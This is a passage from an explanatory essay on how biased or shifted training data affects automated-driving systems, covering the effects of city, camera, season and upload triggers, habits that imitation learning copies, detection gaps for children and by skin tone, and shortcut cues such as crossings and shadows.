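But nearly all of that figure rests on five errors. If chance had produced three or seven, the estimate would have been 3.5% or 7.5%. For independent images, the variance of the corrected error is:

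variance = Σ qₖ² eₖ(1 − eₖ) / nₖ

where qₖ is the share of condition k in the service, eₖ is its error rate and nₖ is the number of test images that show it. As the number of night images falls, the night term grows in inverse proportion.

| Night images in a test set of 1,000 | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 5 | 6.7 percentage points |

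With only five night images, the detector has a 59% chance of making no errors on them. The corrected estimate would then be about 0.5%, which is lower than the uncorrected one and too low by a factor of eleven. With no night images, the formula divides by zero.

Developers can put the same weights into the training loss, so that each night image counts as much as nineteen day images. But a large network may memorise the fifty night images instead of learning what people look like in the dark. Their loss is then close to zero, and multiplying it by the weight changes little. Weighting also relies on the recorded nights resembling those in the ODD. If all fifty images come from well-lit shopping streets, the weights give more influence to images that don't represent the ODD's nights.

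### A different city or country

Public driving datasets come from a few cities. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on a detector that finds cars in lidar data. They trained one version on KITTI, a dataset from the area around Karlsruhe, and another on Waymo's data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, then tested both on the Waymo data. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, the version trained on Waymo data scored 85.3 and the version trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

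The main problem was the size of the predicted boxes. A detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped closely with the true one, and cars in the American data were bigger than those in the German data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about five metres long, while Germany's was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true size without changing its position, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

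A developer can't look up the true size of every passing car, but average sizes are easy to obtain. Resizing the cars in the German data to match the American average, then training further on the result, raised the score to 53.3. Using ten labelled American scenes raised it to 70.9. These are old detectors, and the datasets also used different lidars, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that a difference in car size explained most of what looked like a general failure and was easy to correct once identified.

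More recent experiments often use nuScenes, a dataset from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Boston after training them on either Singapore alone or both cities. A detector trained on both cities had a mean average precision of 16.5, compared with 10.2 when trained on Singapore alone. A model that marks out the road layout as seen from above had a 76.0% overlap with the correct areas when trained on both cities, compared with 43.5% when trained on Singapore alone.

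The model trained on both cities had more than twice as much data, which accounts for some of the difference. It may also have trained on streets that appear in the test. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the nuScenes training and test sets share locations, and that mapping models score significantly lower when researchers separate the locations. The 32-point gap in overlap therefore probably overestimates the effect of changing city. Qian and colleagues also generated artificial images with Singapore's road layouts and Boston's appearance. Pretraining on these images raised the overlap to 50.8%, so changing the visual style closed less than a quarter of the gap.

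Sampling bias also affects planning. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, when trained only on data from Boston. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate of the planned paths was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore.

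A partial check against *RoCA* (2025) suggests that the lack of local data did more harm than any added difficulty of Singapore's streets. *RoCA* also moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore, but then trained it further on Singapore recordings, and the path error there was 0.544 metres. The two papers may not average the error in the same way.

All these planning results come from comparing a planned path with a recording. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, instead let policies drive in a simulator, where one error can lead to the next. A policy trained by imitation in Boston reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenarios, and most of its failures involved leaving the road. A policy from Singapore kept to the left in Boston, as it had learned to do from the recordings, and in one run caused a head-on collision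 after 3.6 seconds.

Even a policy trained to imitate Singapore drivers succeeded in only 55% of Singapore scenarios, so the change of city explains 13 points of the Boston policy's shortfall. Much of the rest probably comes from learning by imitation on a small dataset, since each policy was trained on only 3,200 nine-second scenarios.

Wang and colleagues then adapted the Boston policy by self-play, in which copies of a policy drive among one another and learn from rewards and penalties. They used Singapore's map but no recordings of Singapore drivers, and success rose to between 87% and 94%. Self-play on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore.

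*TerraZero* (2026) gives evidence that local maps are not always necessary. Its policy learned by self-play on maps of US cities, without imitating human driving, and scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, apparently because it had learned to follow the direction of the lanes. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The two studies' results may differ because the Boston policy, unlike the *TerraZero* policy, began as an imitation of drivers who keep right, and its training penalised it for straying far from their behaviour.

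Some skills carry over to new cities even when a model learns them from recordings. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested driving through road works in 17 cities. Further training on scenes from Los Angeles alone brought a model's predicted paths closer to the real ones in most of the cities, including some not in the training data. A developer entering a new city therefore has to measure the loss in performance for each task rather than assume the same loss for all tasks.

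### A different camera

A manufacturer may want to train one vehicle's software on recordings from another. The roads and traffic can be identical, so the recordings represent the ODD in the correct proportions, but the images differ systematically because of how the developer collected them.

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, isolated this effect in a simulator. They recorded the same scenes with two camera arrangements, one from an SUV and one from a subcompact car, whose cameras were 50 cm lower and closer together. Six detectors lost an average of 19.6 points of mean average precision when trained on one arrangement and tested on the other. The loss was about the same in both directions, so neither arrangement was simply worse for training.

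How far scores fell depended heavily on the detector's design. On the subcompact car, a model called StreamPETR scored 52.7 after training on that car's own camera arrangement and 17.3 after training on the SUV's. Another model, BEVFormer, fell only from 61.1 to 50.8. Embacher and colleagues attribute its robustness to how it uses the known position of each camera to collect image features for fixed positions on a grid around the car.

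They also reused old recordings. They built a three-dimensional model of each scene from the SUV's images, then rendered the scene from the height of the subcompact's cameras. Training on these rendered images reduced the average loss on the subcompact from 18.5 points to 7.8.

Changing the width of the camera's view can do even more damage. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered identical scenes with 14 camera arrangements. Three of their four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view changed. These were compact models that scored low even on the cameras they were trained on, so the drop may be a different size in a production system.

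Training on a mix of sensor arrangements can help, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will work well with a new one. Abrecht and colleagues point out that varied camera types and positions can make training data more useful, and *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) cites a simulator study in which this variety made end-to-end driving more robust. However, when Bader and colleagues trained a detector on six arrangements without increasing the total amount of data, it scored 38% to 71% lower on three other arrangements than detectors that had trained on them.

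### Seasons, routes and upload triggers

Developers also introduce sampling bias when they choose when and where to drive. A recording campaign that runs from April to September captures little snow and few evening rush hours in the dark. Test drivers who work office hours produce the 95% daytime data in the example above. When test cars repeat a route, as Uber's did in Tempe, that route's junctions carry far more weight than junctions elsewhere in the city unless engineers thin out the recordings.

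Efficient data collection deliberately distorts how often each driving condition appears in the data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning methods that cover as many of the required conditions as possible in as few kilometres as possible. Drivers following such a plan seek out tunnels, roundabouts and rain, and move on once they have recorded enough of each. This makes the data more complete, but we can no longer use them to estimate how common tunnels are.

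Fleets of customers' cars avoid some of these problems because they drive wherever and whenever their owners do. But they record far more than they can send, so software in the car selects which scenes to upload. A typical trigger uploads a scene when the current model has low confidence or produces inconsistent outputs. The uploaded data therefore depend on the weaknesses of one version of the model and may suit the next version poorly.

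Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 electric scooter riders. The model is unsure about 1,000 of them and confidently classifies the other 9,000 as pedestrians. An uncertainty-based trigger sends the annotators images of the 1,000 uncertain cases but none of the 9,000 confident errors. Weighting the selected images cannot correct this, because the confident errors had no chance of being selected.

Uploading a random 1% of all scenes as well would bring in about 90 of the confident errors. Each scene has a 1% chance of selection, so developers can weight each error by 100 and estimate that there were about 9,000 in total. Most of the random sample will show uneventful driving and teach the model very little, but it lets developers measure what the trigger misses.

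### Habits that imitation copies

Imitation learning copies bad habits along with good ones. Suppose that on a street with a limit of 30 mph, 60% of drivers travel at 30 and 40% at 36. If training penalises the squared difference between predicted and recorded speed, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average:

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 36 = 32.4 mph

Collecting ten times as many recordings from the same street would not remove a bias in the data. A policy trained to imitate drivers can even exaggerate their habits. If 80% of drivers roll through a stop sign, a policy that always picks the most common action will roll through every time.

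An automated car may break a traffic rule because its developers programmed it to, not because it learned to from drivers. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had programmed this human habit as a feature that depended on the speed limit and nearby traffic, and it disabled the feature with a software update. If a policy trained by imitation had picked up the habit, Tesla would have had no such feature to disable and would have had to change the training data or add a rule that overrides the policy.

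A more troubling habit is that drivers may yield less readily to Black pedestrians. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black and three White men cross a street in Portland, Oregon, at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. In 88 crossings, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men before one yielded, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

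*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) describes a similar experiment in Las Vegas, with one Black and one White woman at crosswalks in a low-income and a high-income neighbourhood. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* summarises what appears to be the same study. The experiment found no significant racial difference at the low-income crosswalk. But when the Black woman was already in the road, significantly more cars drove through the high-income crosswalk than the low-income one, a difference not found for the White woman. With only two pedestrians, the study cannot separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them, such as how they walked. The Portland experiment separates these better, although it covers only one crosswalk.

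Neither experiment involved an automated car, but they show that recordings of ordinary driving can contain unequal treatment. Whether a policy learns it depends partly on the policy's inputs. If a separate perception model passes on only positions and the label "pedestrian", the policy has no direct information about skin colour. An end-to-end driving model uses camera images, which can show skin colour. Either kind of policy could learn to yield less in certain neighbourhoods. Whether the car detects people of every skin tone equally well is a separate question.

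Balancing the data would not correct historical bias. Suppose drivers yield to 60% of White pedestrians and 40% of Black pedestrians. Doubling the weight of every recording of a Black pedestrian leaves the rate for Black pedestrians at 40%, because the drivers who yielded and those who did not both count twice. Developers have to change the behaviour the policy learns. They can remove recordings in which the driver should have yielded and did not, or penalise the policy in simulation for failing to yield. Removal works only where enough good driving remains, and human records contain few examples of some manoeuvres, such as emergency braking.

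Developers also have to decide which driving habits are undesirable, because they cannot learn this from the data. Failing to yield to someone because of their race is clearly wrong. Driving at 32 mph where the limit is 30 is illegal, but some engineers might argue that matching the surrounding traffic is safer than holding it up. A written requirement at least makes the developers' decision visible. Without one, the policy will copy whatever the recorded drivers did.

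### Conditions that have passed

Historical bias also arises when the world changes after the data is recorded. If a city's traffic was recorded in 2015, before electric scooters became common there, more thorough sampling from that year would not add them, but recording the city again would. This kind of historical bias is easier to correct than bias that comes from people's bad habits, provided that someone notices the change.

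Old data can also cause recent changes to be underrepresented. Suppose a developer keeps 10 million images from each of five years, and scooters appear only in the last year, in 1% of images. Scooters appear in 0.2% of the whole archive, a fifth of their current share on the street. Deleting the older images would correct the proportion, but it would also discard rare events that are still relevant, such as horses on the road. Giving recent images more weight is a compromise, but it leads to the higher variance described above.

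A change in the law can turn correct labels into wrong ones. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph. Recordings from the previous month show drivers travelling lawfully at 30 on streets where the limit is now 20, and a policy that imitates them would be speeding. New signs create a similar problem for perception, because annotators may have labelled an old design with a meaning it no longer has, or had no class for the new design.

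### Bias on purpose

Some distortions in training data make a car safer. For example, developers add extra examples of dangerous situations to account for their severity. Abrecht and colleagues call the result an "adjusted exposure".

Suppose a detector is used on 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 are in rare and especially dangerous situations, such as stepping out from between parked cars. The developer then retrains the detector on data in which these situations make up 20% of the examples instead of 1%.

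| Situation | Encounters | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 990 | 1,287 |
| Rare and dangerous | 1,000 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,190 | 1,367 |

The overall error rises from 1.19% to 1.37%, so the old detector is better on average. The new one misses 120 fewer people in dangerous situations but 297 more in ordinary ones. The change therefore reduces risk if a miss in a dangerous situation is more than about 2.5 times (297/120) as harmful as a miss in an ordinary one. That is plausible here, but it is a judgement about severity that the developer has to defend.

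False alarms are another cost. A model trained on data with 20% dangerous situations will expect them too often in a world with 1%. If its estimated probabilities were accurate for the training data, developers can correct them with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the odds of danger by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.04

An output of 50% means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.04, a probability of about 4%. A car that brakes hard at an uncorrected output of 50% would therefore brake unnecessarily about 96% of the time. False alarms are also dangerous, because a car behind may not stop in time.

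To correct for oversampling, developers need a record of how often each kind of situation occurs in the operational design domain and how often it appears in the training data. Without it, they cannot undo the distortion later, and they need a separate test set with known proportions to find out how the car will perform on the road.

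## Whether some pedestrians are detected less often

A detector trained on data with few children or few dark-skinned people might miss them more often in traffic. Researchers have tested this by running detectors on street photographs and comparing the share of each group they miss. The detectors missed children much more often than adults. One team also reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, and the press repeated this in 2023, but the difference almost vanished when the team revised its paper.

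### An early result on skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested detectors on BDD100K, a large set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns, to divide the people in the images into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. Annotators often disagreed about the skin tone of small figures, so Wilson and colleagues kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation images.

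They ran eight detectors, all trained on COCO, a general photo collection, and measured average precision under a loose and a strict requirement for how much predicted and true boxes must overlap.

| Required overlap | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |

The two groups score almost the same with the loose requirement, and the 11-point gap appears only with the strict one. The detectors therefore mostly found the darker-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them. An inaccurate box can make a car misjudge where somebody is, but that is much less dangerous than missing the person.

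The 11-point gap is also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by up to 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors scored higher on lighter-skinned people under the strict requirement, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement adds little evidence of a real gap.

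### Eight detectors and a corrected figure

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on 8,311 images from BDD100K and three European datasets, one of which was recorded at night. Two annotators independently labelled people as male or female and as adult or child, and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. Only BDD100K had skin-tone labels, and the label counts match those in Wilson and colleagues' training set.

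The team then ran eight ready-made detectors, four for general objects and four for pedestrians. They counted a person as missed if no predicted box overlapped the true box by more than 50%.

| Group | People labelled | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.32% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.52% |
| Light-skinned people | 2,724 | 30.15% |
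| Dark-skinned people | 789 | 29.71% |

The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so they missed children 1.85 times as often. The abstract gives the difference as 20.14%, but it is 20.14 percentage points. Every detector missed children more often than adults in every dataset, and 30 of the 32 differences were statistically significant.

The relative gap between adults and children was largest for some of the best detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the rate, while PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. A developer who chose PRNet for its smaller relative gap would make both groups less safe.

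The first version of the paper, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a 7.52% gap in detection accuracy between light-skinned and dark-skinned people. King's College London publicised the figure in a 2023 press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*. In the revised paper the gap is 0.44 percentage points, and the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often.

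The revised introduction and skin-tone results give the new figure without mentioning the old one, so the cause of the error is unclear. The age gap barely changed, from almost 20% to 20.14 points, which suggests that the mistake affected only the skin-tone comparison. The introduction still makes the earlier claim of significant bias by age and skin tone, but two sentences later it describes the skin-tone gap as small.

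Individual detectors missed one group more often than the other, but these differences largely cancel out across the eight detectors, leaving an average near zero. RetinaNet missed 8.3% of light-skinned and 4.4% of dark-skinned people, while CSP missed 61.4% and 64.8%. The results give no evidence that detectors generally miss dark-skinned people more often, but a developer would still have to test the particular detector in the car.

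### Detection at night

King's College London also announced that the bias against dark-skinned people grew in low light and low contrast, but the revised results no longer support this for low light. At night, the detectors missed 47.2% of light-skinned people and 44.0% of dark-skinned people. The percentages imply that only 119 dark-skinned people appeared at night, so one detector's miss rate of 2.52% represents three people. In low contrast, some detectors did worse on dark-skinned people and others on light-skinned people.

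The older claim persists in later research. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and colleagues as finding lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. But in Wilson and colleagues' night images, the detector scored higher on darker-skinned people, although there were only 15 of them.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the average miss rate for children rose from 41% by day to 63% at night, while the rate for adults rose from 19% to 38%. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the night data included only 71 children, so the three-point change could easily be chance. In relative terms the gap shrank, since the detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night. The difference between the miss rates for women and men was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 points at night, when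 six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women.

### Whether unequal data are the cause

According to King's College London, a major cause of the gaps was that the training images contained more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. But the corrected figures leave hardly any average skin-tone gap to explain. Underrepresentation is a more plausible explanation for children, who made up only 3% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, notes that children are often in school when people take street photographs, which would be a form of sampling bias.

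But children are also smaller. A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small boxes. They did not compare children with adults of the same apparent size, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of scarce training data.

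A detection gap caused entirely by size would still be dangerous. Suppose a detector finds people only once they reach the apparent height in this example. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes hard. It would detect the adult with nine metres to spare, but would detect the child about a metre too late to stop before reaching them.

Two experiments could separate the causes. In the first, a simulator would render the same street repeatedly, changing only one property of the pedestrian at a time, such as height, skin tone or clothing. Comparing a child and an adult who appear at the same height in the image would show whether anything besides size matters. In the second, developers would train the same network on datasets of equal size with different proportions of children. If the scarcity of children in the training data were the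 cause, the gap in detection rates between children and adults would shrink as that proportion rose.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, ran a version of the first experiment. They used a detector called DETR and real photographs from FACET, a fairness-testing dataset with 50,000 labelled people. DETR found the lightest-skinned people most reliably and the darkest-skinned least. A general advantage for lighter skin remained when they used 1,000 images for each skin tone. But when they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR found darker-skinned people more reliably. The direction of the difference therefore depended on whether images with mixed skin tones were included.

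The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to control the surroundings. They filled a town with one type of pedestrian at a time, collected about 1,000 images, and repeated this with different amounts of fog. Skin tone and gender made little difference, but the detector did worse on small bodies. That difference disappeared for pedestrians close to the car, as one would expect if apparent size were the main cause.

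The skin-tone comparison in CARLA is weaker. It used one pedestrian model for each skin tone, in similar but not identical clothes, with only the face and hands uncovered. Pathiraja and colleagues could not dress the same person in different clothes, so they could not measure the effect of clothing. *RESFL* (2025) also assigns skin tones to CARLA's existing pedestrian models by eye, so the models still differ in other ways. A cleaner test would change only the skin colour of a single model.

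Real photographs provide better evidence on the effects of posture and occlusion, where something hides part of the person. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. The miss rate was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and someone crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side.

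These effects hardly changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues considered only people more than 110 pixels tall, so size in the image does not explain them. A shortage of examples does not always explain them either. The detectors missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often than people with bent elbows, although straight elbows were three times as common in the test images. The detectors were trained on other datasets, but people in those datasets probably hold their arms in much the same way.

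Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned people three times their normal weight in part of the training loss. With the strict overlap requirement, the score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change within the variation between training runs.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues instead added new people to the training data by further training a general detector on a pedestrian dataset. When they counted only high-confidence detections, the extra miss rate for people standing with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 percentage points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

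Neither experiment varied the number of children. Li and colleagues varied the ratio of adults to children, but only in the test data. They removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the age gap remained. This does not show whether the training data affects the gap, because removing adults at random from a test should not change the proportion of them that a detector misses. The evidence therefore supports apparent size as one cause of the age gap, but the effect of unequal training data has not been measured.

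### Other sensors and repeated views

All these results come from single camera images, whereas a car's cameras capture the same pedestrian many times as it approaches. Many automated cars also use lidar and radar, which do not depend on daylight or skin colour. Brandão acknowledged in 2019 that such cars would probably show a different bias from the one he had measured.

Repeated views could help a great deal. Suppose a detector misses a child in 44% of images and an adult in 24%, independently in each image. After five images, it would have missed 1.6% of the children and 0.08% of the adults. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to less than two, although the detector is now about 20 times as likely to miss a child as an adult. In practice the misses are not independent, because a parked car that hides a child's legs in one image will probably hide them in the next. Pathiraja and colleagues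 found that the gap disappeared close to the car, which supports the idea that later views can narrow it, but this helps only if the car still has room to stop.

A car also has to use its repeated views of a pedestrian properly. The Uber car in the Tempe crash failed to do this when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

Lidar should reduce any effect of skin tone or darkness, but some automated cars have no lidar, and lidar detectors still depend on their training data. The lidar detector that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained in Germany did badly in the United States mainly because American cars were larger. A lidar detector trained mostly on adults could have a similar problem with children.

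Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, said in the press release that carmakers do not disclose the details of their pedestrian-detection software. Zhang was "quite sure" that this software had the same biases because carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems. That inference is weak because the size of the gap also depends on the training data, the cameras and the other sensors, and the eight detectors in the study date from 2015 to 2021. But without those details, it is also hard to confirm that the carmakers' software lacks these biases. The Waymo crash rates discussed earlier do not separate child pedestrians from adults. A more informative figure would be the distance at which a company's cars reliably detect each group, by day and at night.

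### Wheelchair users

There is much less evidence about wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) report in *PMMA* that the main driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who do not. Researchers would have to add labels to these datasets to calculate how often a detector misses wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left disability out of their study because annotators cannot identify it consistently in images from a car, although a wheelchair is often visible.

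Existing datasets of mobility aids are a poor substitute. *PMMA* contains about 28,000 images in nine categories, including people in wheelchairs, people pushing them and people with canes or walkers. The participants were graduate students who do not use these aids themselves, filmed in a Montréal car park on a single day. The best of seven detectors reached a mean average precision of 49.5. This score falls when a detector confuses two categories or draws an inaccurate box, as well as when it misses someone, so it does not mean that the detector missed half the people.

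An older set of over 17,000 images shows only indoor settings such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) provide 467 test images in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, but these are meant for identifying types of wheelchair so that vehicles can accommodate them. The paper's models did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones.

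The camera for *PMMA* stood on a four-metre pole, far higher than a camera on a car. Embacher and colleagues simulated a much smaller change in camera position, and detectors still scored many points lower. A developer who wants to know how often a car misses wheelchair users would therefore need images from that car's cameras, including some taken at night and away from crossings.

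## Correlation mistaken for cause in perception

A detector can also miss people because of where they are. In the earlier wheelchair example, the model relied on the white stripes of a crossing and missed the same person fifty metres further on.

### How surroundings become evidence

Object detectors also use pixels outside the object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) explain in *The Elephant in the Room* that a typical detector classifies an object from features in a rectangular region. A person doesn't fill a rectangle, so the features include some of the road behind them, and each feature can also depend on pixels outside the rectangle. If most of the people in the data are standing on white stripes, giving weight to the stripes lowers the average loss.

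Networks may even favour such cues. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), backgrounds often take up most of an image and tend to have simple features, which tend to dominate a network's predictions even when irrelevant.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data that does not hold when circumstances change, because neither thing causes the other in the way the model assumes. A crossing attracts pedestrians, but its presence doesn't make a nearby shape a person. The link often comes from a confounder, a third factor that causes both things. For example, a busy shopping street leads the council to paint crossings and also brings pedestrians, so crossings and pedestrians appear together even when nobody is using the crossing.

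*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes a shortcut as a model's reliance on a cue that predicts the label in the training data without causing it. A shortcut is a property of the model, so two models trained on the same data can differ in whether they rely on a correlation in that data.

### The same evidence on and off a crossing

Suppose a detector examines candidate regions of an image. Near crossings, one region in 20 is a pedestrian, compared with one in 2,000 elsewhere. A certain visual pattern, perhaps a dark upright shape, is 200 times likelier to appear if the region is a pedestrian than if it is something else. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a region with this pattern is a pedestrian:

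odds with the pattern = odds without it × 200

Near a crossing: 1/19 × 200 ≈ 10.5, a probability of about 91%

Elsewhere: 1/1,999 × 200 ≈ 0.1, a probability of about 9%

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose there are 1,000 pedestrians in each kind of place, and the pattern appears in 80% of pedestrians and 0.4% of other regions.

| Place | Candidate regions | Pedestrians with the pattern | Other regions with the pattern | Pedestrians' share |
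|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a crossing | 20,000 | 800 | 76 | 91% |
| Elsewhere | 2,000,000 | 800 | 7,996 | 9% |

Both probabilities are correct for the training data. If the detector can use only this pattern and the location, it minimizes the usual classification loss by outputting exactly these probabilities. But a car that responds only to probabilities above 50% will respond to the 800 people near crossings and to none of the 800 elsewhere.

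The 50% threshold minimises the number of errors, which makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the car should respond whenever:

p / (1 − p) > F / M

Away from crossings the odds are about 0.1, a probability of about 9%, so the car should respond if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Hitting a pedestrian is surely worse than slowing down unnecessarily ten times. It is less clear that the car should make ten emergency stops in traffic to avoid one miss, so a developer might have it slow down at 9% and brake hard only at a higher probability.

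A lower threshold doesn't help the detector adapt when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks close the crossing and people cross further along, where one region in 20 is now a pedestrian. The correct probability there is 91%, but the detector still outputs 9%.

An older model for predicting whether pedestrians will cross made a similar error. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes two people waiting to cross where there was no crosswalk, traffic light or sign. The full model gave them low scores for intending to cross. A version without the component that relates pedestrians to nearby objects gave the correct answer. This is only one scene, but here the extra context did harm. (In the Tempe crash, the software's handling of people away from crosswalks was a written rule, so it is not an example of a learned shortcut.)

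### Judging distance from the road

Shortcuts can also affect where a detector places an object. A single image offers two main cues to the distance Z of a car ahead:

from its size: Z = f × H / h

from its position: Z = f × Y / (y − y₀)

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height, and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y − y₀ is how many pixels below the horizon the car meets the road. The size cue requires knowing the car's real height, while the position cue requires a flat road and a known camera height and angle.

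*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested which cue four networks used to estimate distance. The researchers cut cars out of images from KITTI, the German driving dataset, and pasted them into empty places in other KITTI scenes, at up to three times their original distance. All four networks still estimated a car's distance roughly correctly when only its position in the image changed, and their estimates stayed the same when only its size changed.

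Relying on a car's vertical position in the image to estimate its distance causes errors when the camera tilts. With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a car 30 metres away meets the road 36 pixels below the horizon. Suppose braking tips the camera down and shifts the scene up by ten pixels, so that the car meets the road only 26 pixels below the horizon's usual position. A network that did not correct for the tilt would calculate a distance of 720 × 1.5 / 26, or about 42 metres. In unmodified images, the estimates of a network called MonoDepth reflected about 60% of changes in the horizon's position. A network that corrected for six of the ten pixels would still place the car about 34 metres away.

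MonoDepth also depended on shadows. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, its output showed flat road in their place. Adding a black shadow underneath made both appear, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors. In another test with 60 backgrounds, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick kept the average estimated distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge with about the same contrast against the road did not work. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, so the cue works well there, but an obstacle on a real road may not have one.

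These results describe older models, and developers now train depth models on far more varied data. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) reports that the latest models use tens of millions of images, whereas early models trained indoors failed on KITTI and those trained on KITTI failed indoors. *DepthCues* (2024) tested 20 vision models for information about six depth cues that people use. Depth Anything V2, a specialised depth model, scored highest overall, so newer models may draw on more cues. But a model can contain information about a cue without relying on it, and only a test that sets cues against each other, like van Dijk and de Croon's, would show whether it does.

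A newer experiment shows that driving detectors can still depend heavily on position. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on 25,000 simulated images from a camera at car height, then tested them in another simulated town with the camera at the same height, 70 cm lower or 76 cm higher. The table shows average precision for one detector, GUP Net, under a strict requirement for overlap between the predicted and true 3D boxes.

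| Camera height in the test | Trained at car height | Trained at the test height |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cm lower | 9.5 | 71.0 |
| Car height | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| 76 cm higher | 7.2 | 62.3 |

The last column shows that the new viewpoints were not inherently harder. The main problem was estimating distance, since giving the detector the true distances raised its score with the higher camera from 7.2 to 39.0. Raising a camera makes objects appear lower in the image, as if they were closer, and the detector placed them 63 cm too close on average. Such distance errors probably explain part of the loss that Embacher and colleagues measured when they moved cameras from an SUV to a subcompact.

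An average error of 63 cm would rarely cause a crash by itself, but individual errors can be larger because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in this average. The score fell less under a looser overlap requirement, from 76.5 to 41.0.

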